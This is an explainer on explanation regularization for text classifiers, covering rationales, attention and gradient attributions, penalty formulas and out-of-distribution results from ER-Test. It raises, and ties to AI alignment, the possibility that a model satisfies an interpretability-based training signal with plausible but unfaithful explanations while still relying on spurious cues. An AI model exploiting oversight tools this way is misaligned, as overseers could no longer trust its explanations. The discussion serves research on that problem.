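# Explanation regularization and out-of-distribution generalization in text classification

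## What explanation regularization is and what it is expected to do

Explanation regularization is a method for training text classifiers, programs that sort texts into categories such as positive and negative film reviews. Ordinary training uses texts labeled with the correct category. Explanation regularization also uses the words that people marked as the reason for each label. It adds a term to the training loss, the number that training tries to minimize, and this term grows when the classifier relies on other words. Researchers hope the classifier will still work on texts unlike those in its training data.

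### One review, its label and its rationale

*Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) uses an example from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a collection of sentences from film reviews: "One of the greatest family-oriented, fantasy-adventure movies ever." Its label, the category the classifier should output, is positive.

Most recent work on the method uses a transformer, a kind of neural network that reads a text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A mechanism called attention lets the network's representation of each token draw on the other tokens, in proportions that the network computes for each text. The developers of a transformer such as BERT first train it on large amounts of unlabelled text. Other researchers then fine-tune it by adding a small classification layer and training the network further on labelled examples.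 The resulting classifier outputs a probability for each label. For the review above, the classifier in Kamp and colleagues' example gave "positive" a probability of 0.6.

A rationale is the set of tokens that someone marked as the reason for the label. Here it is the words "the greatest family-oriented", stored as a 1 for each marked token and a 0 for the rest. "Family-oriented" is hardly praise, but it is marked because SST's annotators rated the sentiment of phrases, and later researchers converted those ratings into marks on words. When several people mark the same text, their marks must be merged. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) keeps a token if at least half of the annotators who gave a rationale chose it.

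Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Human-annotated rationales and explainable text classification*, surveyed how researchers collect rationales and found that very few projects ask annotators to mark every relevant word. A token labeled 0 may therefore still be relevant, since the 0 often means only that nobody marked it.

A rationale records a human judgment about the text, while an attribution is a score for each token that estimates how much the token influenced the model's prediction. Researchers compute attributions from attention weights, for instance, or from gradients, which measure how much the output would change if the token's numerical representation changed a little. Suppose the attribution scores for the review were 0.5 for "movies" and 0.1 for "greatest". Explanation regularization would add an alignment penalty to the ordinary classification loss, based on the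 gap between these scores and the rationale. Training would then push the score of "greatest" up and that of "movies" down. The method needs rationales only during training, and afterwards the classifier receives plain text.

### Why a high score can mislead

If a film review ends with "from Steven Spielberg", the name isn't praise, but it can help a classifier predict the label. In *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, Wang and Culotta (2020) trained a simple word-counting classifier on film reviews. It treated "spielberg" as a strong sign of a positive review because many of the director's films had good reviews. They consider a word a genuine sign of sentiment if, all else being equal, it should help to decide the label. "Spielberg" fails this test because replacing the name with "Kevin" doesn't change the sentiment of the sentence.

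A spurious cue is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. Transformers can learn such cues. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023) reports that RoBERTa, a successor of BERT, represented "Spielberg" similarly to words of real praise after fine-tuning on film reviews.

Whether the cue does harm depends on the test data. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) distinguishes in-distribution (ID) data, which are new examples from the same source as the training set, from out-of-distribution (OOD) data, which come from a different source. Standard test sets are made in the same way as the training set, so they are ID and contain the same cues.

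A classifier that relies on a shortcut can score as well on an ID test set as one that does not. Suppose a hypothetical test set has 1,000 reviews, of which 100 name Spielberg, and 90 of those 100 are positive. One classifier labels every review that names Spielberg positive and classifies the other 900 by their opinion words with 90% accuracy. A second classifier ignores the name and classifies all 1,000 by their opinion words, also with 90% accuracy. Both get 900 reviews right. Spielberg then makes a bad film, and 90 of its 100 reviews, all of which name him, are negative. The first classifier gets 10 of these right, while the second gets 90 right if its accuracy holds. If 95 of the original 100 Spielberg reviews had been positive, the first classifier would have got 905 of the ID reviews right, and a developer choosing by ID score would have picked it.

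Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BERT, are you paying attention?*, produced this failure on purpose. They took 500 film reviews and altered half of them, so that sentences in positive reviews ended in exclamation marks and sentences in negative reviews ended in question marks. They then fine-tuned BERT in the ordinary way and measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that accounts for both false alarms and misses. BERT scored 1.00 on test reviews with the same punctuation, 0.83 on unaltered reviews, and 0.00 on reviews with the punctuation swapped. Testing only on the first set would have made the classifier look perfect. Natural cues are rarely so uniform, so the experiment shows how complete the failure can be but gives little evidence of how common it is.

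Without planting a cue, McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT 100 times on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They varied only the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of the classification layer. All 100 classifiers scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ID data. But accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% on sentence pairs with subject and object swapped, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the second sentence doesn't follow from the first. A developer could have learned almost nothing from the ID scores about which classifier would do badly. A comparison between two training methods based on a single run of each may therefore reflect only chance.

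*ER-TEST* (Joshi, Chan et al., 2022) distinguishes three kinds of OOD test: other datasets for the same task, contrast sets and functional tests. For a classifier trained on SST, another dataset might contain restaurant or product reviews. A contrast set contains real examples with small edits that change their meaning, such as replacing "greatest" with "dullest" in the review above. Functional tests use artificial sentences built from templates to test one ability at a time, such as handling negation or typing errors.

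### From support vector machines to transformers

The idea of teaching a classifier with reasons as well as labels is older than transformers. In *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) started from the problem that a film review contains many words, and the label alone doesn't show an algorithm which of them justify it. One of the three researchers went through 1,800 reviews and highlighted the passages that would persuade someone to see or avoid the film, between eight and nine per review. Three of the four annotators they timed took only about twice as long to label and highlight a review as to label it alone.

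Their classifier was a support vector machine (SVM), which in this case gave each word a weight and added up the weights of the words in the review. For each highlighted passage they made a copy of the review without it. They then required the SVM to classify the original more confidently than the copy. For a positive review *x*, its copy *v* and the word weights *w*, the requirement reads

*w*·*x* − *w*·*v* ≥ μ,

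where μ is the margin by which the original must win. (Training could break the requirement at a cost.) The two texts differ only in the highlighted words, so the left side comes down to the combined weight of those words, and the constraint pushes that weight up directly. With 1,600 training reviews, accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%. The 200 test reviews came from the same collection, so this was an ID gain.

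Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, used gradients because a neural network has no single weight for each word that one could increase. A large gradient at some part of the input means that a small change there would alter the output, so they asked people to mark the irrelevant parts and penalized large gradients there. They decided against rewarding large gradients in relevant parts, because a network that is sure of its answer should have small gradients even there, and nobody knows in advance how large they should be. Others later used the same kind of penalty with lists of words that a classifier should ignore.

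The clearest test by Ross and colleagues used images of handwritten digits with a grey patch in a corner of each image. The shade of the patch gave away the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. With ordinary training, the network reached 99.6% accuracy on the training images and 55% on the test images, while the same network without any patches reached 96% on test images. Penalizing gradients in the patches brought test accuracy back to that level. Because the test shades were random, the network could recover only by using the digit itself. However, the researchers knew the misleading cue and could mark it in every image. An annotator who highlights "greatest" in a film review doesn't identify "Spielberg" as a misleading cue, because the name is marked zero like every other unhighlighted word.

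*Learning Credible Deep Neural Networks with Rationale Regularization* (2019) applied the approach to three types of neural text classifier, using expert rationales that marked the relevant words, and reported better generalization to data beyond the usual test set. One of the three used self-attention, the mechanism inside transformers. By 2022, researchers usually studied transformers, but Joshi and colleagues noted that earlier evaluations had relied mainly on ID data, with mixed results. They focused on OOD data. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) still uses the method, training hate-speech classifiers with a loss that pulls their attention towards human rationales.

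### Two links to test separately

The hypothesis behind explanation regularization is that the extra loss makes the model rely more on the rationale words, and that this reliance raises OOD accuracy. A rise in OOD accuracy alone cannot confirm this, because some other effect of the extra loss could have caused it while reliance stayed the same. If reliance rises and accuracy doesn't, the words that people find decisive were less useful to the model than expected.

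Whether the loss changes what the model relies on depends on the attribution. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two qualities of an explanation that researchers often conflate. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, which for an attribution means how closely it matches a human rationale. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects what the model did. To show that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful, Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct answers, but the highlights would have no connection with how the system reached those answers.

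The distinction between plausibility and faithfulness hardly matters for the 2007 SVM, since the constraint acts on the same weights that produce the decision. In a transformer, the alignment penalty acts on an attribution and directly trains its plausibility. As long as the attribution stays faithful, the model can lower the penalty only by changing which words it uses. If the attribution is not faithful, the model may learn to give "greatest" a high score while still basing its prediction on "Spielberg". Ross and colleagues accordingly argue that constraining the explanations should change the model's behavior *if* the explanations describe that behavior faithfully. A good match with human rationales after training does not show that the attribution is faithful because, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, human judgment measures plausibility.

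The problem also matters to researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems do what people intend. In a roundup of papers on the Alignment Forum, Quintin observes that many alignment proposals involve using interpretability tools to guide a network's training. Quintin recommends studying methods like explanation regularization because they let researchers practise with imperfect tools that a network can exploit.

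Greater reliance on the rationale is expected to improve OOD accuracy because words of opinion keep their meaning from one source to the next. "Greatest" is praise in a restaurant review too, while "Spielberg" is useless there. That seems reasonable, though a rationale rarely holds all the evidence. Zaidan and colleagues trained one SVM on only the highlighted passages and another on everything else. Both did worse than an SVM trained on the full reviews. The one trained on the highlighted passages did worst, which may be partly because it was trained on short passages but tested on full reviews. In the example from Kamp and colleagues, however, cutting the review down to "the greatest family-oriented" raised the probability of a positive label from 0.6 to 0.8, so the removed words had been pulling the classifier away from the right answer. How much a classifier gains from greater weight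 on the rationale therefore depends on what the rest of the text contributes, which varies from text to text.

In explanation regularization, the classifier can use the whole text. Some other methods first select words and then classify from those words alone. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2025) simplifies that design by using one model for both steps. Explanation regularization also differs from training a language model to write an explanation with its answer, as in *Regularization Through Reasoning* (2025), because the classifier produces only a label and the rationale affects training through the loss.

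Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, dispute both that the method makes classifiers rely much more on rationale words and that this reliance causes better out-of-distribution accuracy. In experiments with BERT, Herrewijnen and colleagues (2026) ask whether the benefits require human rationales or whether randomly chosen tokens would work as well.

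## How the training loss compares a model's attributions with a human rationale

In their 2026 experiments with BERT, Herrewijnen and colleagues illustrate explanation regularization with the review "I hate this movie". Its label is negative and its rationale is the word "hate", so the marks for its four words are (0, 1, 0, 0).

### One training step

A training step starts with a forward pass, in which the network takes the review as input and outputs a probability for each label. Suppose the correct label is "negative" and the network gives it a probability of 0.6. The usual classification loss is the negative natural logarithm of the correct label's probability, which is 0.51 here.

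An attribution method then scores the four words. Suppose the scores are (0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.4), so that "movie" counts for more than "hate". A formula turns the gap between these scores and the marks into one number, the alignment penalty. Mean absolute error, one of the common formulas, gives 0.35. The training program adds the two losses:

total loss = classification loss + λ × alignment penalty

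The total loss is 0.86 with a penalty weight λ of 1 and 0.55 with a λ of 0.1. The program calculates how the total would change if each weight in the network changed slightly (the gradient of the loss), then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the total. In practice, it averages over a batch of texts before each update. Joshi and colleagues used batches of 32 and went through the training set at most 25 times. For texts without a rationale, they used only the classification loss.

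Joshi and colleagues stopped training once the combined loss on held-out data had failed to improve for ten passes. This rule can favor a classifier that matches the rationales better but classifies no better. Ferreira and colleagues chose their training settings by classification loss alone.

### Attribution methods that can guide training

An attribution method can guide training only if it is differentiable, meaning the program can calculate how a small change in the network's weights would alter the attribution scores. It also has to use little time and memory, because it runs at every training step. Ferreira and colleagues used some of the more thorough methods only to check finished models, because those methods needed too much of both to use in training.

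The cheapest source of scores is attention, which the network computes anyway. BERT-style classifiers put an extra token, called CLS, in front of the text and read the label from its final representation. Each layer contains several attention heads, which are separate attention calculations running side by side. In one head, the weight that CLS gives to token *i* is

*a*ᵢ = exp(*q*·*k*ᵢ/√*d*) / Σⱼ exp(*q*·*k*ⱼ/√*d*),

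where *q* is a vector computed from CLS, *k*ᵢ is a vector computed from token *i*, and *d* is the length of these vectors. The weights are positive and sum to one. Researchers usually take them from the last layer, though they differ over which heads to use.

The studies also differ in how they combine the attention heads. Ferreira and colleagues and Herrewijnen and colleagues average the weights over the heads and compare the result with the rationale. Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021), in *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, compare each chosen head with the rationale and average the errors. This is stricter because if the target for "hate" is 0.5 and two heads give it 0.9 and 0.1, the average weight equals the target although neither head's weight does.

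Stacey and colleagues also tried adding a new attention layer on top of the network. It gives each token a weight, forms the weighted sum of the tokens' final representations, and passes that sum to the classifier. The weights therefore directly affect the decision. But by the last layer, the representation of a word such as "hate" contains information from the other words, so a high weight at that position doesn't prove that the word itself influenced the decision.

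The same problem affects ordinary last-layer attention. Attention rollout addresses it by following attention down through all the layers. At each layer it averages the table of attention weights with a table in which every token attends only to itself:

*R* = 0.5 *A* + 0.5 *I*.

*A* is the attention matrix, and *I* is the identity matrix, which represents the part of each token's representation that the layer passes on unchanged. Multiplying the matrices of all the layers estimates how much each input token contributes to the CLS representation at the top layer.

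For example, a two-layer network might have CLS attend only to the position of "hate" in the upper layer. In the lower layer, the position of "hate" attends only to "movie", and CLS attends only to itself. Last-layer attention gives "hate" a score of 1 and "movie" a score of 0. Rollout gives each word 0.25 and CLS the remaining 0.5, because half of what CLS received from the position of "hate" came from "movie".

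Ferreira and colleagues call last-layer attention a local method, because it describes a single layer, and rollout a global one. A penalty on last-layer attention also changes the lower layers, because their output feeds into the last layer, but it does not directly penalize what those layers attend to. With rollout, the gradient has an additional term that runs through the attention of every layer below. A network can therefore satisfy a local penalty more easily than a global one without changing which words it uses. Rollout still leaves out parts of the network, such as the feed-forward calculations between attention layers.

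Input×gradient is also global, and it covers the whole path from the input to the output. A token enters the network as a list of numbers. The method multiplies each number by the gradient of the output with respect to it, then adds the products to get the token's score. If "hate" enters as (0.2, −0.1) and the gradients are (3, 1), the products are 0.6 and −0.1, and the score is 0.5. Joshi and colleagues compute the scores for the correct label, even when the model predicts another, because the human rationale justifies the correct one.

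Training with gradient-based attributions requires differentiating twice. The program first differentiates the model's output with respect to the input to compute the attribution. It then differentiates the penalty on that attribution with respect to the network's weights to determine how to change them to lower the penalty. For example, suppose a model has one input *x*, one weight *w* and the output *wx*². Its gradient with respect to *x* is 2*wx*, so input×gradient gives an attribution of 2*wx*². The derivative of this attribution with respect to *w* is 2*x*², so at *x* = 3, raising *w* by 0.01 raises the attribution by 0.18. Attention weights require only the second differentiation because the forward pass already computes them.

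The gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues has the same structure. Critical Data's *ExplanationRegularization*, a software implementation of their method, adds this to the classification loss:

λ × Σ mask × (∂ log *p*(*y*|*x*)/∂*x*)²

The mask is 1 for the parts of the input that the model should ignore, and *p*(*y*|*x*) is the probability of label *y*. Because the loss already contains a derivative, training requires second derivatives. Joshi and colleagues chose input×gradient over more elaborate gradient methods because it needs only one backward pass per text to produce the scores, while others need several.

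*UNIREX* (2022) instead uses a learned extractor, a component that outputs the word scores and is trained together with the classifier. The framework can train the extractor for faithfulness as well as plausibility. To save computation, Joshi and colleagues left out the faithfulness objective and trained their UNIREX extractors only for plausibility and classification. Leaving it out removes the main reason to believe that the scores describe the classifier. Ferreira and colleagues do not count designs with a separate extractor as explanation regularization.

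### Turning marks into targets

Attention weights sum to 1, but a binary rationale sums to the number of words it marks, which is 3 for the SST review with the rationale "the greatest family-oriented". The loss would still penalize a classifier that put all its attention on those three words, because their weights cannot all be 1.

Stacey and colleagues solve this by dividing each mark by the total number of marks:

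*d*ᵢ = *e*ᵢ / Σₖ *e*ₖ,

where *e*ᵢ is the original 0 or 1. Each of the three marked words gets a target of one third and every other word gets 0. Ferreira and colleagues do the same for attention and rollout. The division also turns the annotator's silence about relative importance into a claim that all marked words matter equally, so "the" has the same target as "greatest".

Herrewijnen and colleagues use the softmax function instead, which raises the constant *e* (about 2.72) to the power of each mark and divides each result by the sum of the results. For "I hate this movie", the target is 0.475 for "hate" and 0.175 for each of the other words. A marked word always gets 2.72 times the target of an unmarked one, so in a long text with few marked words, most of the target goes to unmarked words. Their collection of full-length film reviews averages 489 tokens, 33 of them marked. At those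 averages, the marked words together get only 16% of the target, and a classifier that matched it perfectly would put 84% of its attention on unmarked words. Dividing each mark by the sum of the marks would give the marked words 100%.

Input×gradient scores don't sum to one and can be negative, so Ferreira and colleagues keep the marks at 0 and 1 for this method. Joshi and colleagues multiply the scores by 100 and then bring them into the range from 0 to 1 with the sigmoid function, which maps 0 to 0.5, large positive numbers to nearly 1 and large negative numbers to nearly 0. Raw scores are often so small that, without the multiplication, the sigmoid would leave them all close to 0.5. With it, a raw score of 0.05 becomes 0.99 instead of 0.51. Joshi and colleagues mention no exception for attention, although attention weights are never negative and the same procedure would leave every word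 at 0.5 or higher.

Later researchers disagree about which attention targets Joshi and colleagues used. Ferreira and colleagues cite them for division, while Herrewijnen and colleagues list them among the users of softmax. That list is weak evidence, because it also includes Ferreira and colleagues, whose own paper describes division. Anyone repeating these experiments would first need to establish which targets Joshi and colleagues used, because the two kinds differ so much on long texts.

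### What each penalty rewards

Joshi and colleagues compared six formulas for the penalty. Below, *n* is the number of tokens, *a*ᵢ is the attribution of token *i*, and *r*ᵢ is its target. The example keeps the binary target (0, 1, 0, 0), which already sums to one.

Mean absolute error averages the distances between attributions and targets:

(1/*n*) Σ |*a*ᵢ − *r*ᵢ|

For the attributions (0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.4), the error is (0.1 + 0.7 + 0.2 + 0.4)/4 = 0.35. If the score for "hate" stays at 0.3 but some of the score for "movie" moves to "I" and "this", giving (0.2, 0.3, 0.25, 0.25), the error is still 0.35. When the attributions sum to one, the scores for the other words total one minus the score for "hate", and the error doesn't depend on how that total is divided among them. Only raising the score for "hate" lowers the error.

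Mean squared error squares each distance first:

(1/*n*) Σ (*a*ᵢ − *r*ᵢ)²

The loss falls from 0.175 to 0.164 between the two sets of attributions. Because errors are squared, one large error adds more to the loss than several small ones with the same sum, so lowering the score of a single dominant wrong word reduces the loss even if the score of "hate" doesn't rise.

Huber loss is a hybrid of the two. Joshi and colleagues define it as half the mean squared error when the mean absolute error is below a threshold δ, and otherwise as

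δ × (mean absolute error − δ/2).

They set δ to 1. Because their attributions and marks all lie between 0 and 1, the error never exceeds 1, and the Huber loss equals half the mean squared error. Their Huber runs were therefore equivalent to squared-error runs with half the penalty weight, and any difference between the two sets of results must come from that halving or from chance.

The cross-entropy formula in their paper is

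−(1/*n*) Σ *r*ᵢ log *a*ᵢ.

Unmarked words have a target of 0 and add nothing to the cross-entropy, which is −(log 0.3)/4 = 0.301 for both sets of attributions. This penalty rises steeply as a marked word's score approaches 0, so it has the strongest effect on marked words that the attributions nearly leave out. If the score of "hate" fell from 0.3 to 0.01, cross-entropy would rise from 0.301 to 1.151, while the absolute error would rise only from 0.35 to 0.495.

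Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

(1/*n*) Σ *r*ᵢ log(*r*ᵢ/*a*ᵢ)

Terms with a target of 0 count as 0. For "hate" the target is 1, so the formula again gives 0.301.

Order loss, which Joshi and colleagues took from earlier work, considers only whether the marked words rank above the unmarked ones. If *m* is the highest attribution among the unmarked words, the loss is

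Σ (min(*a*ᵢ/*m* − 1, 0))²,

summed over the marked words. In the first set of attributions "movie" is the highest unmarked word, and the loss is (0.3/0.4 − 1)² = 0.0625. In the second set no unmarked word scores above 0.25, so "hate" ranks first and the loss is zero. From then on the penalty has no effect, although 70% of the score still lies on unmarked words.

Joshi and colleagues recommend order loss for noisy rationales, in which annotators have marked some words that don't matter. The loss allows marked words to differ in importance, but it still penalizes any marked word that scores below the highest-scoring unmarked word. If the marked words "the", "greatest" and "family-oriented" had scores of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2 and the highest unmarked word had 0.2, the loss would be 0.25, all of it from "the".

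Herrewijnen and colleagues add a penalty called attention mass, which sums the attention on unmarked words and divides by *n*. Like absolute error, it doesn't depend on how that attention is distributed among them.

| Penalty | (0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.4) | (0.2, 0.3, 0.25, 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 0.350 | 0.350 |
| Mean squared error | 0.175 | 0.164 |
| Huber loss (δ = 1) | 0.088 | 0.082 |
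| Cross-entropy, as printed | 0.301 | 0.301 |
| KL divergence, as printed | 0.301 | 0.301 |
| Order loss | 0.0625 | 0 |
| Attention mass | 0.175 | 0.175 |

### Two formulas that coincide and results that do not

The printed formulas for cross-entropy and KL divergence are identical for any binary rationale, since log(1/*a*) equals −log *a*. Dividing the marks so that they sum to one would make KL divergence lower than cross-entropy by (log 3)/*n* when three words are marked. This difference doesn't depend on the network, so it doesn't affect the update. Training with either formula should produce the same classifier if everything else is equal.

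Joshi and colleagues nevertheless report different results for the two when they guided training with UNIREX on natural language inference. The average in-distribution F1 over three seeds was 69.1 with cross-entropy and 74.7 with KL divergence. The standard deviations were below 2 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. They must therefore have run at least one formula that differs from the one they printed.

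The standard form of binary cross-entropy has a second term for the unmarked words:

−(1/*n*) Σ [*r*ᵢ log *a*ᵢ + (1 − *r*ᵢ) log(1 − *a*ᵢ)]

It gives 0.511 for the first set of attributions and 0.501 for the second. The extra term is important when the scores come from a sigmoid and need not sum to one, because without it a model could bring the penalty to zero by giving every word a score of 1. Joshi and colleagues also write that all their penalties except order loss generally push down the scores of unmarked words, which fits the standard form better than the printed one.

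The instructions published with Joshi and colleagues' code include an example command that applies cross-entropy to the marked words and absolute error to the unmarked ones, each with a weight of 0.5. That mixture isn't among the six formulas in the paper, and the instructions contain no formula for KL divergence. It is safest to treat "cross-entropy" and "KL divergence" in their results as names of two different penalties whose exact forms are uncertain.

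### Why the penalty weight needs tuning

The same λ can make the penalty dominate training or have almost no effect, depending on the penalty's formula and the texts. Herrewijnen and colleagues measured how large each penalty was for a BERT model before any training on the task. They used full-length film reviews, SST's short review sentences, social-media posts labeled for hate speech, and reader comments labeled for their stance on a topic.

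| Penalty before training (Herrewijnen and colleagues) | Film reviews | SST | Hate speech | Stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of tokens | 489 | 22 | 27 | 128 |
| KL divergence | 0.084 | 0.098 | 0.085 | 0.12 |
| Attention mass | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Mean squared error | 0.0000008 | 0.00002 | 0.0007 | 0.000005 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.00072 | 0.00075 | 0.0026 | 0.0008 |
| Order loss | 0.0001 | 0.059 | 0.0002 | 0.00007 |

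A classifier that gives two labels equal probability has a classification loss of about 0.69. On the film reviews with λ = 1, squared error would add roughly a millionth of that, while attention mass would add more than the classification loss itself. (The attention-mass figures must be plain sums. Divided by 489 tokens, the value could not exceed 0.002.)

Text length affects the loss because attention weights sum to one. In a text of 489 tokens the average weight is about 0.002, and squaring makes it far smaller. Herrewijnen and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that squared error, absolute error and order loss are all sensitive to length. Absolute error is almost the same for 489 tokens as for 22, and squared error is 35 times larger for the hate-speech posts than for SST, although the texts are about equally long. Because length is only one of several influences,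 a simple correction for it could not replace tuning.

To put the penalties on a common scale, they multiplied each one by a "balance modifier", the initial classification loss divided by the initial penalty. With λ = 1, both losses should then start out equal. However, the published modifiers don't match the penalties in the table. For squared error on the film reviews, 0.69 divided by 0.0000008 is about 870,000, but the published modifier is about 54 million. Even losses of equal size might not influence training equally, because the gradient determines how the weights change. For example, KL divergence and cross-entropy can differ in size and still have the same gradient.

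They then searched for the best penalty weight λ and learning rate together, with 20 trials for each setting. For BERT with squared error on film reviews, the chosen λ fell as the training set grew, from 61.4 with 100 examples to 8.6 with 200, 0.34 with 500 and 0.10 with all 1,472. Absolute error on the same reviews showed no such trend, with values of 1.13, 0.13, 25.51 and 0.61. With so few trials to tune both values, chance probably accounts for much of the variation.

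Stacey and colleagues searched a much narrower range of λ, from 0.2 to 1.8, and settled on 1.0 for BERT and 0.8 for DeBERTa, a later model of the same type. Their penalty sums the squared errors over the tokens without dividing by *n*, so for a text of 50 tokens, a λ of 1 in their work is equivalent to a λ of 50 with the averaged formula.

Joshi and colleagues kept λ at 1 throughout. They scaled the scores to between 0 and 1, which should have prevented penalties as small as those in the table. But the formulas still differ in strength. In their Huber runs, for example, the penalty was half the squared error. Their results therefore partly reflect differences in effective weight, not just in the type of penalty.

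The attribution method also changes the scale of the penalty. Ferreira and colleagues used mean absolute error on SST for all their classifiers. After training, the penalty on held-out data was 0.040 with attention and 0.432 with input×gradient, largely because only the attention targets sum to one. They tried λ values of 0.6, 1.0 and 1.4 and chose 1.0 for every method, but that range is too narrow to offset a tenfold difference in scale. In a wider test with values up to 100, even a small λ lowered the penalty with attention, while rollout needed a larger one. With both methods, the classification loss rose as the penalty fell.

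Ferreira and colleagues also tried a formulation in which nobody has to choose λ:

minimize the classification loss, subject to alignment penalty ≤ *b*

To find a realistic bound *b*, they first trained models on the penalty alone and recorded its minimum values. They set the bound for held-out data to the average of those minimums and the bound for training data to about one and a half times the corresponding average. During training, an optimizer adjusts the weight on the penalty, raising it while the penalty is above the bound. This distinguishes a penalty that failed to help from one that was too weak to take effect, but it doesn't guarantee better classification or a faithful attribution.

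## Which attribution methods and penalties improve accuracy on unseen data

Joshi and colleagues combined three attribution methods with six penalties and compared the resulting eighteen versions of explanation regularization with ordinary training. Most versions that used attention or input×gradient scored higher on data from other sources, while most that used UNIREX's learned extractor scored lower. But the team trained each version only three times, and the ordinary classifiers' scores varied so much that chance could explain the gains in sentiment analysis. The evidence is somewhat stronger for natural language inference, where accuracy on data from the training source seems to have risen too.

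### Three ways to test a classifier outside its training data

The simplest of ER-Test's three tests evaluates a model on a different dataset for the same task. For sentiment analysis, Joshi and colleagues train a classifier on SST's short film reviews and test it on Amazon product reviews, Yelp restaurant reviews and Movies, a set of full-length film reviews annotated by Zaidan and colleagues. For natural language inference, they train on e-SNLI, whose sentences are image captions, and test on MNLI, which covers written and spoken English on many topics.

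Testing on a second dataset uses real text, but topic, length and style all change together, so a gain doesn't show which change the classifier handles better. The test can also miss spurious cues that both datasets share. SST and Movies both contain film reviews, so a classifier that treats "Spielberg" as praise may do well on both.

Contrast sets address this weakness because an edit can change the correct label while leaving such a cue in place. For example, if "Spielberg's greatest film" is changed to "Spielberg's dullest film", a classifier that relies on the name labels both versions positive and gets the second wrong. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* recommends that a dataset's creators write the edits by hand.

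The main measure for these sets is contrast consistency, the percentage of examples for which the classifier labels the original and all its edited versions correctly. Suppose a test has four reviews with one edited version each. Classifier A gets both versions of the first two reviews right, but only the original of the third and only the edited version of the fourth. Classifier B gets both versions of the first three reviews right and both versions of the fourth wrong. Both classifiers score 75% on the originals and 75% on the edited versions, but A's consistency is 50% and B's is 75%.

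Contrast sets cover only examples that someone found a way to edit. In sentiment analysis they may also favor explanation regularization, because the words an editor changes to reverse a review's sentiment are often the ones an annotator would mark as its rationale. A classifier could do well on a contrast set and still fail on restaurant reviews that express praise in words it has never seen.

Joshi and colleagues group the functional tests into four categories:

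- Vocabulary tests add or replace words, for example by inserting a positive phrase.
- Robustness tests add typing errors, punctuation or random web addresses.
- Logic tests add negation.
- Entity tests swap names, places or numbers that shouldn't affect the answer.

The score is the failure rate, the percentage of examples the classifier gets wrong. These tests can locate a weakness precisely, but template sentences are simpler and more uniform than real ones, so a low failure rate does not guarantee good performance on real text.

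### The experiment

All the classifiers use BigBird-Base, a transformer similar to BERT that accepts up to 4,096 tokens, long enough for the reviews in Movies. Joshi and colleagues trained it on SST or e-SNLI with a human rationale for every training text. They paired each of three attribution methods (input×gradient, last-layer attention and UNIREX) with each of the six penalties, and ran every combination and a baseline without an alignment penalty with three seeds. In further experiments, they varied the source and number of rationales and the annotation time.

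They used the same settings throughout instead of tuning them for each combination. They chose the penalty weight, the learning rate and the attribution scores' multiplier of 100 based on how far the penalty fell during training on SST. This avoids choosing settings by their OOD results, but it may favor sentiment analysis over natural language inference, and some penalties over others.

Earlier researchers built the contrast sets and functional tests from other datasets. For sentiment analysis, the contrast set contains edited IMDb film reviews, and the functional tests concern flights. For natural language inference, the contrast set is LIT (Linguistically-Informed Transformations).

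### Results on unseen datasets

The table gives accuracy in percent for sentiment analysis, and macro F1 (the average of each label's F1 score) multiplied by 100 for e-SNLI and MNLI.

| Training | SST (ID) | Amazon | Yelp | Movies | e-SNLI (ID) | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularization | 94.22 | 90.72 | 92.07 | 89.83 | 76.18 | 46.15 |
| Input×gradient, absolute error | 94.11 | 92.02 | 94.55 | 95.50 | 78.77 | 52.41 |
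| Input×gradient, order loss | 94.37 | 89.47 | 87.95 | 84.50 | 79.11 | 55.26 |
| Attention, absolute error | 93.89 | 92.18 | 94.75 | 96.17 | 76.94 | 50.26 |
| UNIREX, absolute error | 94.65 | 90.15 | 92.07 | 94.50 | 73.28 | 44.23 |
| UNIREX, cross-entropy | 94.05 | 86.37 | 83.55 | 74.67 | 69.05 | 40.94 |

Input×gradient with an absolute-error penalty left accuracy on SST almost unchanged and raised it on all three unseen datasets. Accuracy rose by 2.48 points on Yelp, which removed almost a third of the baseline's errors, and by 5.67 points on Movies.

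In sentiment analysis, order loss with input×gradient scored slightly higher than the baseline on SST but about 4 points lower on Yelp and 5 points lower on Movies. The three Movies runs had a standard deviation of 10.15 points, so at least one must have performed very poorly. The same combination gave the best result on MNLI, 9.11 points above the baseline.

The next table covers all eighteen combinations. Its sentiment columns are averages over Amazon, Yelp and Movies, and the baseline average is 90.87. The MNLI baseline is 46.15.

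| Penalty | Sentiment: input×gradient | Sentiment: attention | Sentiment: UNIREX | MNLI: input×gradient | MNLI: attention | MNLI: UNIREX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 90.92 | 94.14 | 83.30 | 54.23 | 48.60 | 46.98 |
| Absolute error | 94.02 | 94.37 | 92.24 | 52.41 | 50.26 | 44.23 |
| Huber loss | 91.55 | 94.16 | 88.83 | 53.97 | 50.32 | 46.73 |
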